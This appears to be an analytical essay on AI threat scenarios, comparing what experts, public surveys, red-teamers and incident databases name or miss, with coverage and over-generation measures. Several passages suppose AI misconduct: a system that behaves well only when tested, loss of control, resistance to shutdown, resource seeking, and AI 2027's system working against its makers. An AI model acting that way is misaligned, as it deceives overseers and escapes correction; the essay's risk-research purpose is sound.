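# Who writes AI threat scenarios, and which failures each source misses

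## What a threat scenario is and how omissions are measured

An AI threat scenario describes how an AI system could become involved in harm, from the initial cause, through the events it sets off, to the resulting damage. AI companies write these scenarios to decide what to test before they release a system, while governments and researchers write them to decide what to regulate or study. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments that developers made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit all call on the makers of the most capable systems to assess large-scale risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) observes that these texts mostly leave the method open.

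Developers are unlikely to test for a failure that isn't on their list of threat scenarios, so it matters who writes the list. The writers include experts in fields such as biosecurity, members of the public, contractors whom companies pay to attack their systems, and language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Each group has its defenders, and each probably leaves something out. These omissions are hard to identify, mostly because someone must first specify what a complete list would include.

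### The basic terms

Suppose a cook whose friend has a nut allergy asks a chatbot for nut-free recipes. The chatbot returns a recipe that includes a cereal containing nuts, without a warning. The cook follows the recipe and the friend has an allergic reaction. The survey in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) presented this story to members of the US public, but only up to the faulty recipe.

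The whole path from request to reaction is a threat scenario. The term comes from computer security, and NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as a set of discrete threat events, tied to one or more threat sources and "partially ordered in time". "Threat" there tends to suggest an attacker, but nobody attacks anyone in the nut story. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that "threat modeling" implies a threat actor, while some AI risks do not necessarily involve a clear one. The wide sense of "threat", which includes accidents, is the useful one for comparing authors.

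A threat model is the set of scenarios that an organisation has chosen to analyse and defend against. The firm behind the recipe chatbot might include the allergy story and a theft of customer data, and leave out election propaganda. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the largest AI developers' common threat models involve AI products helping to build biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and automating AI research. Writers use the term inconsistently. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025), a threat model is a broad category and a scenario is one concrete instance of it, while *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that writers on AI alignment seem to mean by "threat model" what safety engineers call a hazardous event. Anyone comparing two organisations' threat models should check whether they are lists of scenarios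 or single scenarios.

A failure mode is a recurring way in which an AI system, or the people and institutions around it, can go wrong. Li and colleagues label the recipe a failure of commonsense reasoning, and they give the same label to a chatbot's denial that any African country's name begins with K. Because one failure mode can appear in many scenarios, studies of omissions usually count failure modes and ignore plot details.

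A taxonomy sorts failure modes, or risks, into named categories. Li and colleagues took theirs from earlier work, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), which built it from publicly reported incidents. Its four categories are failures of design, of development and evaluation, of release, and of use. Every count of the failures a source named depends on how someone sorted them, and the sorting can be disputed. For example, a person who blames the cook for not reading the ingredients would file the nut story under improper use, but that choice could be argued. Specialists also disagree. Li and colleagues asked eight responsible-AI experts to check 24 scenarios, with four experts checking each one. In three cases, at least two of the four rejected the intended label.

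### Who writes the scenarios

Authors are better sorted by who is invited and on what terms than by what they do, because very different groups do the same activity. One example is red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking an AI system to expose harmful behaviour. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Some organisers asked for no particular expertise, others recruited crowdworkers, and others wanted licensed professionals. The work lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. Incentives included fixed fees, prize money and appeals to contribute to AI safety.

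Domain experts are asked to contribute because of what they know. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, had guidance from more than 100 independent experts. An open public exercise is a survey, writing task, contest or testing event that people can join without specialist credentials. A festival event where anyone can try to break a chatbot is an open public exercise, even if it offers a prize. It would be contracting if a company paid the same people to make the same attempts to its own brief. Payment alone does not make an exercise contracting. Li and colleagues paid each respondent $1.82, but their survey is still a public exercise because no client had told the respondents which failures to look for.

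The client's brief limits what a contractor can find, so a gap in the contractor's report may come from the brief. Under one real set of instructions, people had to "make the AI behave badly" and could decide the rest themselves. Another set covered a single risk area, divided into subcategories. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise's coverage of risks is "a design decision rather than a discovery".

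Language models are the remaining source. A person prompts a model to generate large numbers of scenarios or attacks on another model. Of the 228 works in the review, 190 described automated approaches, most using generative AI. Because a person still writes the prompt, it is again unclear whose gap an omission reflects.

### Imagining, recording, publishing

A failure can be left out of a list at three steps. The recipe team may not think of hidden nuts. An engineer may think of them but not write them down because the risk form has no suitable box. Or the engineer may write them down and a manager may cut them from the public document. A reader of that document can't tell these cases apart, because the failure is missing from it each time. Only the first case is a failure of imagination. The other two are examples of filtering, which means losing an idea after someone has had it.

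Model cards, the documents that developers attach to AI models to describe their uses and limits, show how misleading a blank can be. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collected the cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found 64,116 with a section on risks. About 85% of those sections held nothing of substance, and in 52,983 of them the developer had left the default template in place. Leaving the template in place doesn't mean that a developer could think of no way for the model to go wrong.

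Company filings can omit risks that employees have identified. *Whose Risks Count* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the risk disclosures that the companies involved had made to US securities regulators. Half of the incidents belonged to a type of risk that the company had disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next filing. But the law requires companies to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important, which may not include a harm to the public at large, even if many employees have worried about it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers document every scenario they identify and share the list with relevant stakeholders. This would let an outsider tell whether a missing scenario was removed or never thought of.

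### Three kinds of reference list

To identify omissions, a researcher needs a list of what should have been included, but no authoritative list exists. Jackson and colleagues, whose paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, found no objective criteria for a "sufficient" set of scenarios, even in cybersecurity, where the taxonomies are mature. Researchers have to choose among imperfect lists, of which there are three main ones.

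One option is to pool every failure that any source named. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) does this with 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. A pooled list is broad, and it can include disasters that have not happened. But it leaves out any failure that every source missed, so it can't count that omission against any of them, and estimating how many such failures there are takes other methods. Prolific authors also contribute more of the list than others do, which raises their scores when they are measured against it.

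Records of past incidents look more solid because somebody was actually harmed. The best known are the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers' submissions, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers news reports automatically. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) describe six filters that a harm must pass through to enter such a database. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise it as an AI failure, a record has to survive, the record has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

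Incident reporting easily captures dramatic harms to articulate English speakers but misses most slow or diffuse harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that emotional dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce an event for anyone to report. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases from 2024 in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two cases, but by extending OpenAI's published figures to other chatbots, they roughly estimated that there were 2.4 million such conversations.

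The habits of a few volunteers also affect what the AI Incident Database contains. Of its 5,866 submissions by 2026, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. In *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), one prolific submitter said they stopped looking for further reports on an incident when new articles were no longer interesting or when they ran out of time. Incident records also cannot include catastrophes that have not happened yet, so a source that warns of unprecedented disasters will always seem to exaggerate if it is compared only with past incidents.

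The remaining candidate is a list of the failures that happen after the sources have written their scenarios. A researcher fixes the scenarios at a certain date and waits, so hindsight cannot influence them, which is an advantage over the other lists. But later events are subject to the same gaps in reporting, and a short wait favours failures that are quick and common. A useful warning can also be mistaken for a false alarm. If the recipe firm reads the allergy scenario and fixes its chatbot, nobody falls ill and the scenario looks wrong. The method is close to self-defeating for the worst cases because, as Jackson and colleagues note, the point of modelling a catastrophe is to avoid having to observe it.

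### The over-generation ratio

With a reference list in hand, a researcher can ask two things about a source. Coverage is the share of the list's failure modes that the source names at least once. Over-generation concerns proportion: a source over-generates a failure mode if it gives that mode a larger share of its scenarios than the mode has in the reference list, and under-generates it if the share is smaller. Dividing one share by the other gives a ratio:

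over-generation ratio = share of the source's scenarios ÷ share of the reference list

A ratio of 1 means the two shares match. In an invented example, a source writes 100 scenarios, and 30 of them are about loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct it. Loss of control takes up 10 of the 100 entries in a pooled reference list. The ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.10 = 3, so loss of control's share of the source's scenarios is three times its share of the list. If the list gave loss of control a different share, the ratio would change even though the source's scenarios stayed the same.

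| Reference list (all figures invented) | Loss of control in the list | Loss of control in the source | Ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled lists of all sources | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 3 | Over-generated |
| Past incidents | 2 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 15 | Over-generated |
| Events after the scenarios were written | 40 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.75 | Under-generated |

The author who looked obsessive in the first two rows looks complacent in the last.

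The choice of comparison list changes the result with real data too. Rao and colleagues used one taxonomy to sort three bodies of material: the risks in developers' model cards, the risks in researchers' published frameworks, and the harms in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025. Misinformation made up 10% of the developers' risks, 6% of the researchers' risks and 13% of the recorded harms. The developers' ratio is therefore about 1.7 against the researchers' list and about 0.8 against the recorded harms, so whether they talk about misinformation too much or too little depends on the list used. Malicious use made up 4% of the developers' risks, 17% of the researchers' and 22% of the recorded harms. The developers under-generated it on either comparison, and that finding deserves much more trust than one that changes with the list.

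Even then, a high ratio does not prove a mistake, because a rare failure that could kill thousands may well deserve more scenarios than its frequency alone would justify. The formula also fails when a source names a failure mode that is missing from the reference list, because it then divides by zero and a real discovery looks like unlimited exaggeration.

The width of the categories also changes the results. Allmendinger and colleagues found that half of the incidents went undisclosed when they matched by 24 types of risk. Using the same filings, they got 42% when they matched by seven broad domains and 26% when they accepted any disclosed AI harm as a match.

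### Naming a failure and rating one

All of these measures apply to scenarios that a source came up with. Many studies instead give people a list of dangers and ask how likely or serious each one is. Li and colleagues used both methods in one survey. They gave some of their 960 respondents only the opening of a story, such as the request for a recipe, and asked what could go wrong. The others also read the failure and judged how likely something similar was in the real world.

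People who had to think of a failure themselves mostly named poor-quality output (27.8% of responses) and hallucination, in which a chatbot makes things up (26.7%), and seldom mentioned malicious use. People who read a ready-made failure tended to rate the ones caused by users as most likely, and everyone who saw the story of students handing in chatbot-written essays rated it very likely. Li and colleagues concede that the study's design may explain part of this gap, because most of the stories cast the respondent as the user and few people volunteer that they would misuse a chatbot. Still, whether a researcher concluded that the public is alert to misuse might have depended on which method they used.

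Ratings show how seriously people take a scenario once somebody has raised it. They can't show which scenarios people would have left out, because the researcher supplies the scenarios. The same limit applies to some of the evidence on language models. Jackson and colleagues discuss "LLM-simulated experts", language models that stand in for human specialists and estimate probabilities in a risk model, and report promising work in which these estimates correlate closely with human ones. That correlation is evidence of how models judge scenarios they are given, but it doesn't show whether they would have thought of those scenarios themselves.

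## The case for experts

Experts are the obvious people to ask for threat scenarios, since they should foresee failures that nobody else would. How well they do this depends partly on their method. The AI Risk Repository, for example, came from a literature synthesis, in which a team merges risks that others have published into one list and doesn't have to imagine new ones.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. Twelve people spent six weeks on a 40-page background paper, and a group of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists then matched harms to technical fixes and noted where no fix existed. Some of the gaps they found take practical knowledge to notice, such as weak defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions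 in text that an AI system reads. But the hosts already favoured openness in AI. Their series of meetings began in 2023 with an open letter calling it "an antidote not a poison", and a workshop run by hosts with other views might have produced a different list of gaps.

A small team can also write a story, as Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors did in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI systems to speed up its own AI research. Chinese spies steal one of its models, the race between the US and China tightens, and staff find evidence that their newest system is working against them. The story has two endings. In one, the company presses on and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control of its systems, which leaves a handful of people with enormous power.

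The team wrote the story one period at a time, asking at each stage what would plausibly come next, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are role-playing games for specialists. One player might play the US president, another the head of an AI company and a third the AI system itself. A facilitator announces a development, the players decide how to respond, and the game jumps forward a few months. The game can expose a failure that no player would have written down alone, because it arises from several people each acting sensibly.

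Stories and games show how one failure leads to another, which lists rarely do. Lists treat model theft and loss of control as separate entries, but in *AI 2027* the theft is part of the reason managers are tempted to ignore a warning about their own system. However, a story only comes true if every step happens. If a story has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole story has about a 33% chance of happening (0.8⁵), however convincing each step feels.

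### What insiders can see

The best argument for using experts is that they can identify some failures before anyone has been publicly harmed. They understand how a technology or an institution operates, so they can work out failures that follow from mechanisms outsiders can't see.

Slattery and colleagues give an example from research on multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact. Researchers took driving models that had learned either American or Indian conventions for making way for an emergency vehicle. When they mixed the two kinds, the models blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios, although they shared the goal of clearing a path. Nobody could predict this failure by riding in one of the cars, and it can't appear in an accident database until both kinds of car share a real road.

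In training, developers can reward or correct only the behaviour they observe. A system that could tell when it was being tested might behave well in tests and pursue other aims afterwards, and its test results would look the same as those of a safe system. Someone who trains chatbots has reason to think of this failure, unlike a member of the public who judges them by their answers.

Safeguards can also cause harm that is hard to see from outside. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind noted in 2021 that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models had biased the models' predictions against marginalised groups. Most people would see less toxic speech simply as an improvement. Institutions also have workings that outsiders don't see. A regulator may not know what a company knows about its product, and a company under pressure from rivals may cut its safety checks short.

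A mechanism can show that a failure is possible, but it is little help in estimating how often the failure will happen. It is also hard to check, because the people who can find flaws in a technical argument are mostly other specialists, who may share the author's assumptions. For failures without an incident record, experts are probably both the best source available and the hardest to correct.

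### How the AI Risk Repository was built

The repository is the best place to see what experts write down when they try to be comprehensive. In April 2024 Slattery and colleagues searched Scopus, an index of academic research, and seven preprint sites for documents that classify AI risks. Software that learned from the reviewers' choices ranked the documents by how likely they were to be relevant. The team expected the search to find four key papers they already knew. Three appeared, but the software had ranked the fourth several thousand papers further down, and the team reached it only after switching to a different ranking model. They also followed citations in both directions and asked experts, including those who had written the documents they found, what was missing.

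Five people then copied out the risks, keeping the original wording where they could. The team based its categories on Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks, changing it whenever risks didn't fit. Many didn't, most often those about failures of AI systems themselves, attacks on them, and competition between developers. The current version has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

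The team excluded documents that were not in English, that covered a single sector such as medicine, or that covered a single category of risk. One would expect to find the deepest specialist knowledge in those documents. The repository mostly shows what experts write when they survey the whole field, so it may underrepresent what a virologist or a power-grid engineer could contribute.

The first release, in August 2024, held 777 risks from 43 documents. Version 4, the latest, came out in December 2025 and added nine frameworks and about 200 risks, bringing the total to 1,725 risks from 74 documents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). Slattery and colleagues published the breakdown in March 2026.

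| Category | Share of risks, 2024 | Share of risks, 2026 | Share of documents, 2024 | Share of documents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 24% | 26% | 76% | 78% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 14% | 16% | 68% | 73% |
| Human-computer interaction | 8% | 7% | 41% | 52% |
| Misinformation | 7% | 5% | 44% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 1% | 1% | 12% | 21% |
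| Multi-agent risks | no category | 3% | no category | 7% |
| AI welfare and rights | under 1% | under 1% | 2% | 3% |

The main domains have barely changed. Most of the changes are in smaller topics, and the clearest is the new subdomain for multi-agent risks. Five documents mention these risks, all from 2024 or 2025. Only two mention AI welfare, the possibility that people could mistreat an AI system capable of suffering. The first was a framework published in 2016, and the second came nine years later, in 2025.

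The share of risks that experts attribute to decisions or actions by AI systems has also changed, falling from 51% in the 2024 release to 42% in 2026. The share attributed to decisions or actions by humans rose from 34% to 38%. This doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, since 31 of the 74 documents are additions with different authors.

The 26% in the top row covers more than rogue AI, so it doesn't show that experts are preoccupied with that threat. The domain's largest part, at 8% of all risks, is lack of capability or robustness, meaning systems that don't work well enough. AI systems that pursue their own goals against human wishes make up another 7%.

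A topic's share of the catalogued risks can also differ from the share of documents that mention it. Multi-agent risks and false or misleading information each make up 3% of the catalogued risks, but 7% of the documents mention multi-agent risks and 37% mention false or misleading information. A few specialised documents can give a topic a noticeable share of the entries even when most experts don't mention it. One of the five documents on multi-agent risks, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, covers no other subdomain.

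### Two communities with different worries

"Experts" is also a broad term, covering two research communities that study what can go wrong with AI. AI ethics deals mainly with unfairness, accountability and the harms of systems already in use. AI safety deals mainly with making systems reliable and preventing dangerous behaviour, including by systems that don't exist yet. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They drew up a list of risks for each field, and one of them labelled each paper with up to three risks after reading its title and abstract. The table shows some of the most common labels and some of the rarer ones.

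| Ethics label | Times assigned | Safety label | Times assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in automated decisions | 843 | Suboptimal modelling choices | 282 |
| Lack of suitable fairness measures | 319 | Robots and other physical deployments | 154 |
| Incorrect encoding of values | 195 | Misspecified goals and rewards | 145 |
| Gaps in liability and accountability | 161 | Instrumental goals, such as seeking resources | 120 |
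| Emotional dependency on AI | 17 | Recursive self-improvement | 37 |
| Wage polarisation and job loss | 15 | Resistance to shutdown | 34 |
| Psychosis or suicidal thoughts | 5 | Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | 21 |
| Incitement to violence | 0 | AI consciousness, morality and welfare | 3 |

The ethics column fits that field's reputation, but the safety column only partly fits its own. AI safety researchers write far more often about poor modelling choices and other ordinary engineering faults than about machines that refuse to be switched off, which outsiders tend to associate with the field.

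The low counts for emotional dependency and suicidal thoughts stand out more given Mengesha and colleagues' estimate of 2.4 million mishandled conversations in a single year. The ethics papers, which run from 2018 to mid-2025, received the label for psychosis or suicidal thoughts five times. Ethics researchers pride themselves on studying present-day harm, but they seem to have largely missed this example of it.

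There are three reasons to be cautious about all these counts. More than half of the ethics papers come from the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, where one would expect papers on fairness. Researchers also write papers about what they can study and publish, which may not be what worries them most. Finally, no second reader checked the labels.

The communities also pay little attention to each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score how much each paper engaged with the other field's positions and combined the two fields' concerns. They classed 95.4% of papers as disengaged, and 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never referred to the other field. The researchers checked 272 papers by hand, but their agreement with the model was modest until they read its reasons and revised some of their own scores. The finer distinctions are therefore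 uncertain, though 95% is high enough that the overall finding would hold even if many scores were wrong.

This separation probably leaves gaps that researchers in both fields miss. Only 163 papers substantially engaged with the other field or combined the two fields' concerns, and only six of those addressed the dangers of many AI systems acting at once. A panel of experts from one field may therefore miss much of what experts in the other know, and adding more members from the same field wouldn't help much.

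### Gradual disempowerment

In January 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*, which describes a gradual catastrophe with no villain. They observe that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to make and pass on ideas. If AI systems take over more of that work, institutions will depend less on people and have less reason to look after them.

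Competition keeps the process going, since a company or state that insists on using people loses ground to one that doesn't. Companies that no longer need workers can also use their wealth to influence the state, and a state that no longer needs its citizens' taxes has less reason to resist that influence. Voting and consumer choice might remain but matter less each year, even if every AI system involved does exactly what its operator asked.

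Gradual loss of control appeared late in expert lists. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a framework in the latest release of the repository, treats it as a risk separate from sudden loss of control. The MIT AI Risk Initiative added the framework in December 2025, nearly a year after Kulveit and colleagues' paper. None of the repository's 24 subdomains is specifically about gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues' paper isn't among the 74 documents, but the rule against documents about a single category of risk would probably have excluded it anyway.

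Experts had thought of most of the parts much earlier. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a slow loss of human influence in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. The repository's entry on loss of human agency describes organisations handing control to AI systems to stay competitive. Slattery and colleagues trace this idea to a 2022 paper by Dan Hendrycks. About a third of the documents mention loss of agency in some form.

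So the delay was more in getting the idea onto the lists than in having it. The lists' format is a likely cause. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario involves job losses, concentrated power, competition, weak governance and lost autonomy, and the repository has a separate subdomain for each. Slattery and colleagues put each risk in the single category that suited it best, and they acknowledge that the repository can't capture interactions between risks. Such a scheme can easily miss a scenario made of interactions, even if it includes every part. This is only one case, and people remember it because the idea later attracted attention, so it doesn't show how many other slow failures are missing.

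### Do expert lists copy one another?

Unfair discrimination appears in 63% of documents. Dozens of experts may have reached the same conclusion independently, or they may all have read the same few papers. If they read the same papers, their agreement is worth much less, and all their documents will miss whatever those papers left out.

The sceptic can find a fair amount of support in the repository. Four lead authors account for nine of its 74 documents. Weidinger is the lead author of three, and two of these, from 2021 and 2022, each cover 13 subdomains, nearly all the same. By November 2025 the 2021 paper had 1,106 citations, more than any other document in the collection. Several documents review earlier literature, so the same risk can be counted in the original work and again in each review. The search probably added to this repetition, because following citations and asking authors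 for recommendations tends to lead to people who already know one another's work.

Even the tools for measuring expert opinion share a source. Slattery and colleagues built their categories on Weidinger's taxonomy, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took the main headings of their ethics list from the same line of work. A risk that doesn't fit well under Weidinger's headings may therefore be hard to count in both studies. People who use a borrowed list also tend to overlook what it leaves out. In a 1978 experiment by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, even car mechanics largely failed to notice when major branches were missing from a diagram of why a car won't start.

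Wholesale copying would make the documents look alike, but their coverage varies widely. The median document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the range is 1 to 20. If each document covered eight subdomains chosen at random, each subdomain would appear in about a third of the documents. The actual shares range from 3% for AI welfare to 63% for discrimination, so the choices do cluster. But they would cluster in the same way if the experts were independently responding to the same obvious problems.

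The repository doesn't record where each document got its ideas, so it can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. It is therefore sensible to treat repetition as weak evidence. Ten frameworks that list the same risk are stronger evidence than one, but much weaker than ten independent judgements.

### Does a low count mean a low priority?

Defenders of experts also argue that an expert who leaves out a risk may have considered it and decided that it mattered less than the others. Someone writing a framework for customer-service chatbots has good reason to skip AI welfare, and a list that gave every conceivable risk equal space would help nobody. On this view, a low count reflects the kind of judgement experts are expected to make.

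The evidence on multi-agent risks partly supports the defence. Only 7% of the repository's documents mention these risks, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assigned a safety label for goal conflicts between AI systems 66 times and another for coordination failures a further 66 times. Plenty of specialists therefore knew about the problem while general frameworks were leaving it out, so experts as a group didn't fail to imagine it. This doesn't show that the frameworks' writers considered the risk and decided to omit it, since they may not have read the papers.

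The number of entries for a risk, whether high or low, is a poor guide to how important experts think it is. Competitive dynamics make up 1% of the catalogued risks, yet MIT Sloan's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* identifies competitive pressure as a threat that businesses should know about. A topic can get few entries simply because there is little to subdivide. "Companies race and cut corners" is one entry, while discrimination splits easily into hiring, lending, policing and so on.

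### What experts name too often and too rarely

Past incidents give the firmest comparison, because Rao and colleagues use a single taxonomy to classify both researchers' frameworks and recorded harms. In their figures, the researchers' over-generation ratio is about 0.5 for misinformation and 0.8 for malicious use. Researchers therefore under-generate misinformation by roughly half and malicious use by about a fifth, relative to past incidents.

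The same comparison would probably show that experts describe AI systems pursuing their own goals more often than such cases occur. Half of the repository's documents mention these systems, and a database of harms up to January 2025 had few such cases to record. This is an inference from separate sources, and the result would reflect how new the technology is as much as it reflects the experts.

The repository can show how one group of experts differs from the rest, but it can't be used to judge experts as a whole, because they wrote it and their overall ratio would be 1 by construction. Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity account for about 49% of the risk labels that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assigned from their ethics list, while discrimination and toxicity make up 14% of the repository's risks, a ratio of about 3.5. Malicious use accounts for 33 of some 4,140 ethics labels, or 0.8%, against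 16% of the repository, a ratio of about 0.05. The two studies draw their categories differently, so the exact values mean little. Still, the twentyfold gap in malicious use is hard to attribute to definitions, and it suggests that a panel made up only of ethics experts would need outside help to cover that risk.

None of these yardsticks works for AI welfare. Two documents out of 74 is very few, but a database of past harms can't show whether it is too few, because nobody can record a harm to an AI system until people agree that it can be harmed.

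## The case for open public exercises

The best argument for asking the public is that people who live with a system know its uses, side effects and victims better than its designers do. Experts can often work out from a system's design how it might fail, but they know less about what people do with it after its release. A chatbot's developer doesn't decide whether someone uses it to plan a dinner, draft a legal letter or get through a lonely evening, and the possible harms depend heavily on that choice.

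### Uses, side effects and victims

One respondent to Li and colleagues' survey wrote that AI had helped cure their psychological problems and choose their nutritional supplements, and that they sometimes used chatbots for company. A designer might have guessed each of these uses, but the respondent knew from experience that one person could rely on AI for all three. One of the experts who checked the survey's stories was unsure when a use counts as "unanticipated", since people can ask a general-purpose chatbot for anything.

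*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes first-order effects, such as whether an answer is accurate or insulting, from second-order effects, which follow from people using a system over time. Developers mostly test chatbots with fixed sets of single questions, which can reveal only first-order effects. A teacher, by contrast, might notice that her students no longer draft their own essays, even if every answer the chatbot gave them was correct. Schwartz and colleagues expect that involving people outside the developer's organisation would reveal unforeseen uses and gradual declines in performance, but theirs is a position paper and doesn't measure whether it does.

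The victims may also understand a harm better than the people who classify it. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) lists several criticisms of developers' in-house red teams, including that they favour the developers' own categories of harm over those users might choose, and that they aren't diverse enough. A public testing exercise in Singapore found that the stereotypes that matter vary from place to place, according to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026). Race may matter more in Singapore, and religion or geography elsewhere. A developer with a category called "stereotypes" may therefore still not know which ones would hurt people in a particular country.

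However, people who live with a system see only part of it. Someone who uses a chatbot sees its answers, but doesn't see where the company got its training data and may never meet the stranger whose phone number the chatbot gives out. If the argument is right, the public should be good at naming failures that users see and much worse at naming the rest.

### Asking what could go wrong

Li and colleagues' results fit this prediction closely. Their 24 stories covered 12 failure modes. About 20 people read each story in full, and about 20 others read only the opening. Those who read only the opening named poor output and hallucination most often, and both appear in a chatbot's answers. Poor output includes wordy or robotic answers, which anyone who uses a chatbot will have seen.

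These respondents rarely mentioned malicious use, problematic data collection, unanticipated uses or developers' failure to explain a system's limits. The first two are common in public incident reports. Rao and colleagues found that malicious use made up 22% of the harms in the AI Incident Database, so when asked an open question, the public mentions it less often than its share of past incidents would suggest.

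The survey also asked respondents to describe a possible consequence, and their answers show how the role of user narrows the consequences people think of. In one story, a bored person asks the chatbot for the addresses of fun places nearby. Among people who saw only this request, the most common answers were lost productivity (eight people) and bodily injury (four). In the full story, the chatbot replies with an address and a real person's name, email address and phone number. People who read this version readily recognised the harm to a stranger. Ten of them mentioned the exposure of private information, which fewer than a fifth of those who saw only the request had thought of.

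Respondents did better when the person at risk was someone the user knows. The nut-allergy story and the story about African countries illustrate the same failure mode, but people expected very different results. Of the roughly 20 people who read the nut story to the end, 17 predicted an injury. People who read the other story, in which the user is preparing a trivia night, mostly predicted the spread of false beliefs or a loss of trust. Respondents could tell from the setting which mistake might kill somebody, but a list of failure modes would group the two together.

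As Li and colleagues acknowledge, most of the stories cast the respondent as the user, which could explain much of the absence of malicious use. It is a weaker explanation for the absence of data collection, because suspecting a company of taking data without permission doesn't require respondents to imagine themselves doing wrong.

The sample probably explains some of that second gap. About 93% of respondents had used a generative AI tool, and 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of US adults in a Pew Research Center study. The recruitment notice mentioned generative AI, which probably attracted people interested in it. The 63 non-users raised data collection more often than users did, and one wrote that the technology was built on "the theft of intellectual properties and plagiarism". An open exercise can still miss a failure if the people who object to that failure most don't sign up.

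### Asking about misuse and failure separately

A survey by Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Particip-AI*, gives a better idea of what the public can name when asked. They recruited 300 people in the US, aiming for equal numbers from five ethnic groups and two age groups, and 295 responded. Respondents read about two hypothetical technologies. One resembled current chatbots, and the other, set five to ten years in the future, had expert knowledge and could connect to other devices. Respondents listed tasks each could do and picked the task they thought AI would change most.

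The respondents then answered two questions about the harms that might follow from using AI for that task, one about misuse or unintended consequences and one about what would happen if the technology performed badly. The table gives the share of responses that mentioned each harm, and one response could mention several.

| Harm | Question about misuse | Question about poor performance |
|---|---|---|
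| Social and psychological effects (all) | 35.3% | 26.4% |
| Manipulation of people | 12.9% | 1.0% |
| Mental harm | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Economic impact | 32.5% | 33.6% |
| Physical effects | 16.9% | 29.8% |
| Data security and privacy | 10.5% | 3.1% |
| Human extinction | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| Environmental harm | 1.4% | 1.7% |

The same people considered the same task both times, but mentions of manipulation almost disappear in the second column and mentions of physical harm nearly double. The number of people who mentioned extinction falls from about 17 to about six. Some respondents may have avoided repeating their previous answer, but the wording probably accounts for most of the larger differences. Differences of a point or two mean little, because the researchers coded only about a quarter of the responses by hand and used GPT-4 for the rest, and agreement between the human and GPT-4 coding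 was moderate to substantial.

These answers also help explain the puzzle in Li and colleagues' survey. Members of the public readily thought of manipulation, theft or stolen data when a question pointed them towards misuse, so their failure to mention it elsewhere is poor evidence that they can't imagine it. This is an inference, because the two surveys used different people and tasks, but it suggests that an organiser who wants to hear about misuse should ask about it directly.

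Mun and colleagues compared the answers with harms that experts had listed. The main themes partly overlapped with a 2023 framework by Irene Solaiman and colleagues. Respondents added or gave more detail on some harms, including distrust of AI, stalled progress and distrust of institutions. One respondent expected a failing medical system to reduce people's trust in doctors. Respondents mentioned environmental harm and the treatment of workers who prepare training data less often than experts do. Users don't see either of these, or data collection, in a chatbot's answers.

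The public may have been more alert to mental harm than at least one group of specialists. About one in eight responses to the misuse question mentioned it, whereas Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh applied the label for psychosis or suicidal thoughts to only five of 1,775 ethics papers. The comparison is loose, since "mental harm" in the survey also covers a discouraged language learner, and few of these responses predicted what companion chatbots would do. Still, the respondents named a broad area of harm that Mun and colleagues considered largely overlooked in research and regulation.

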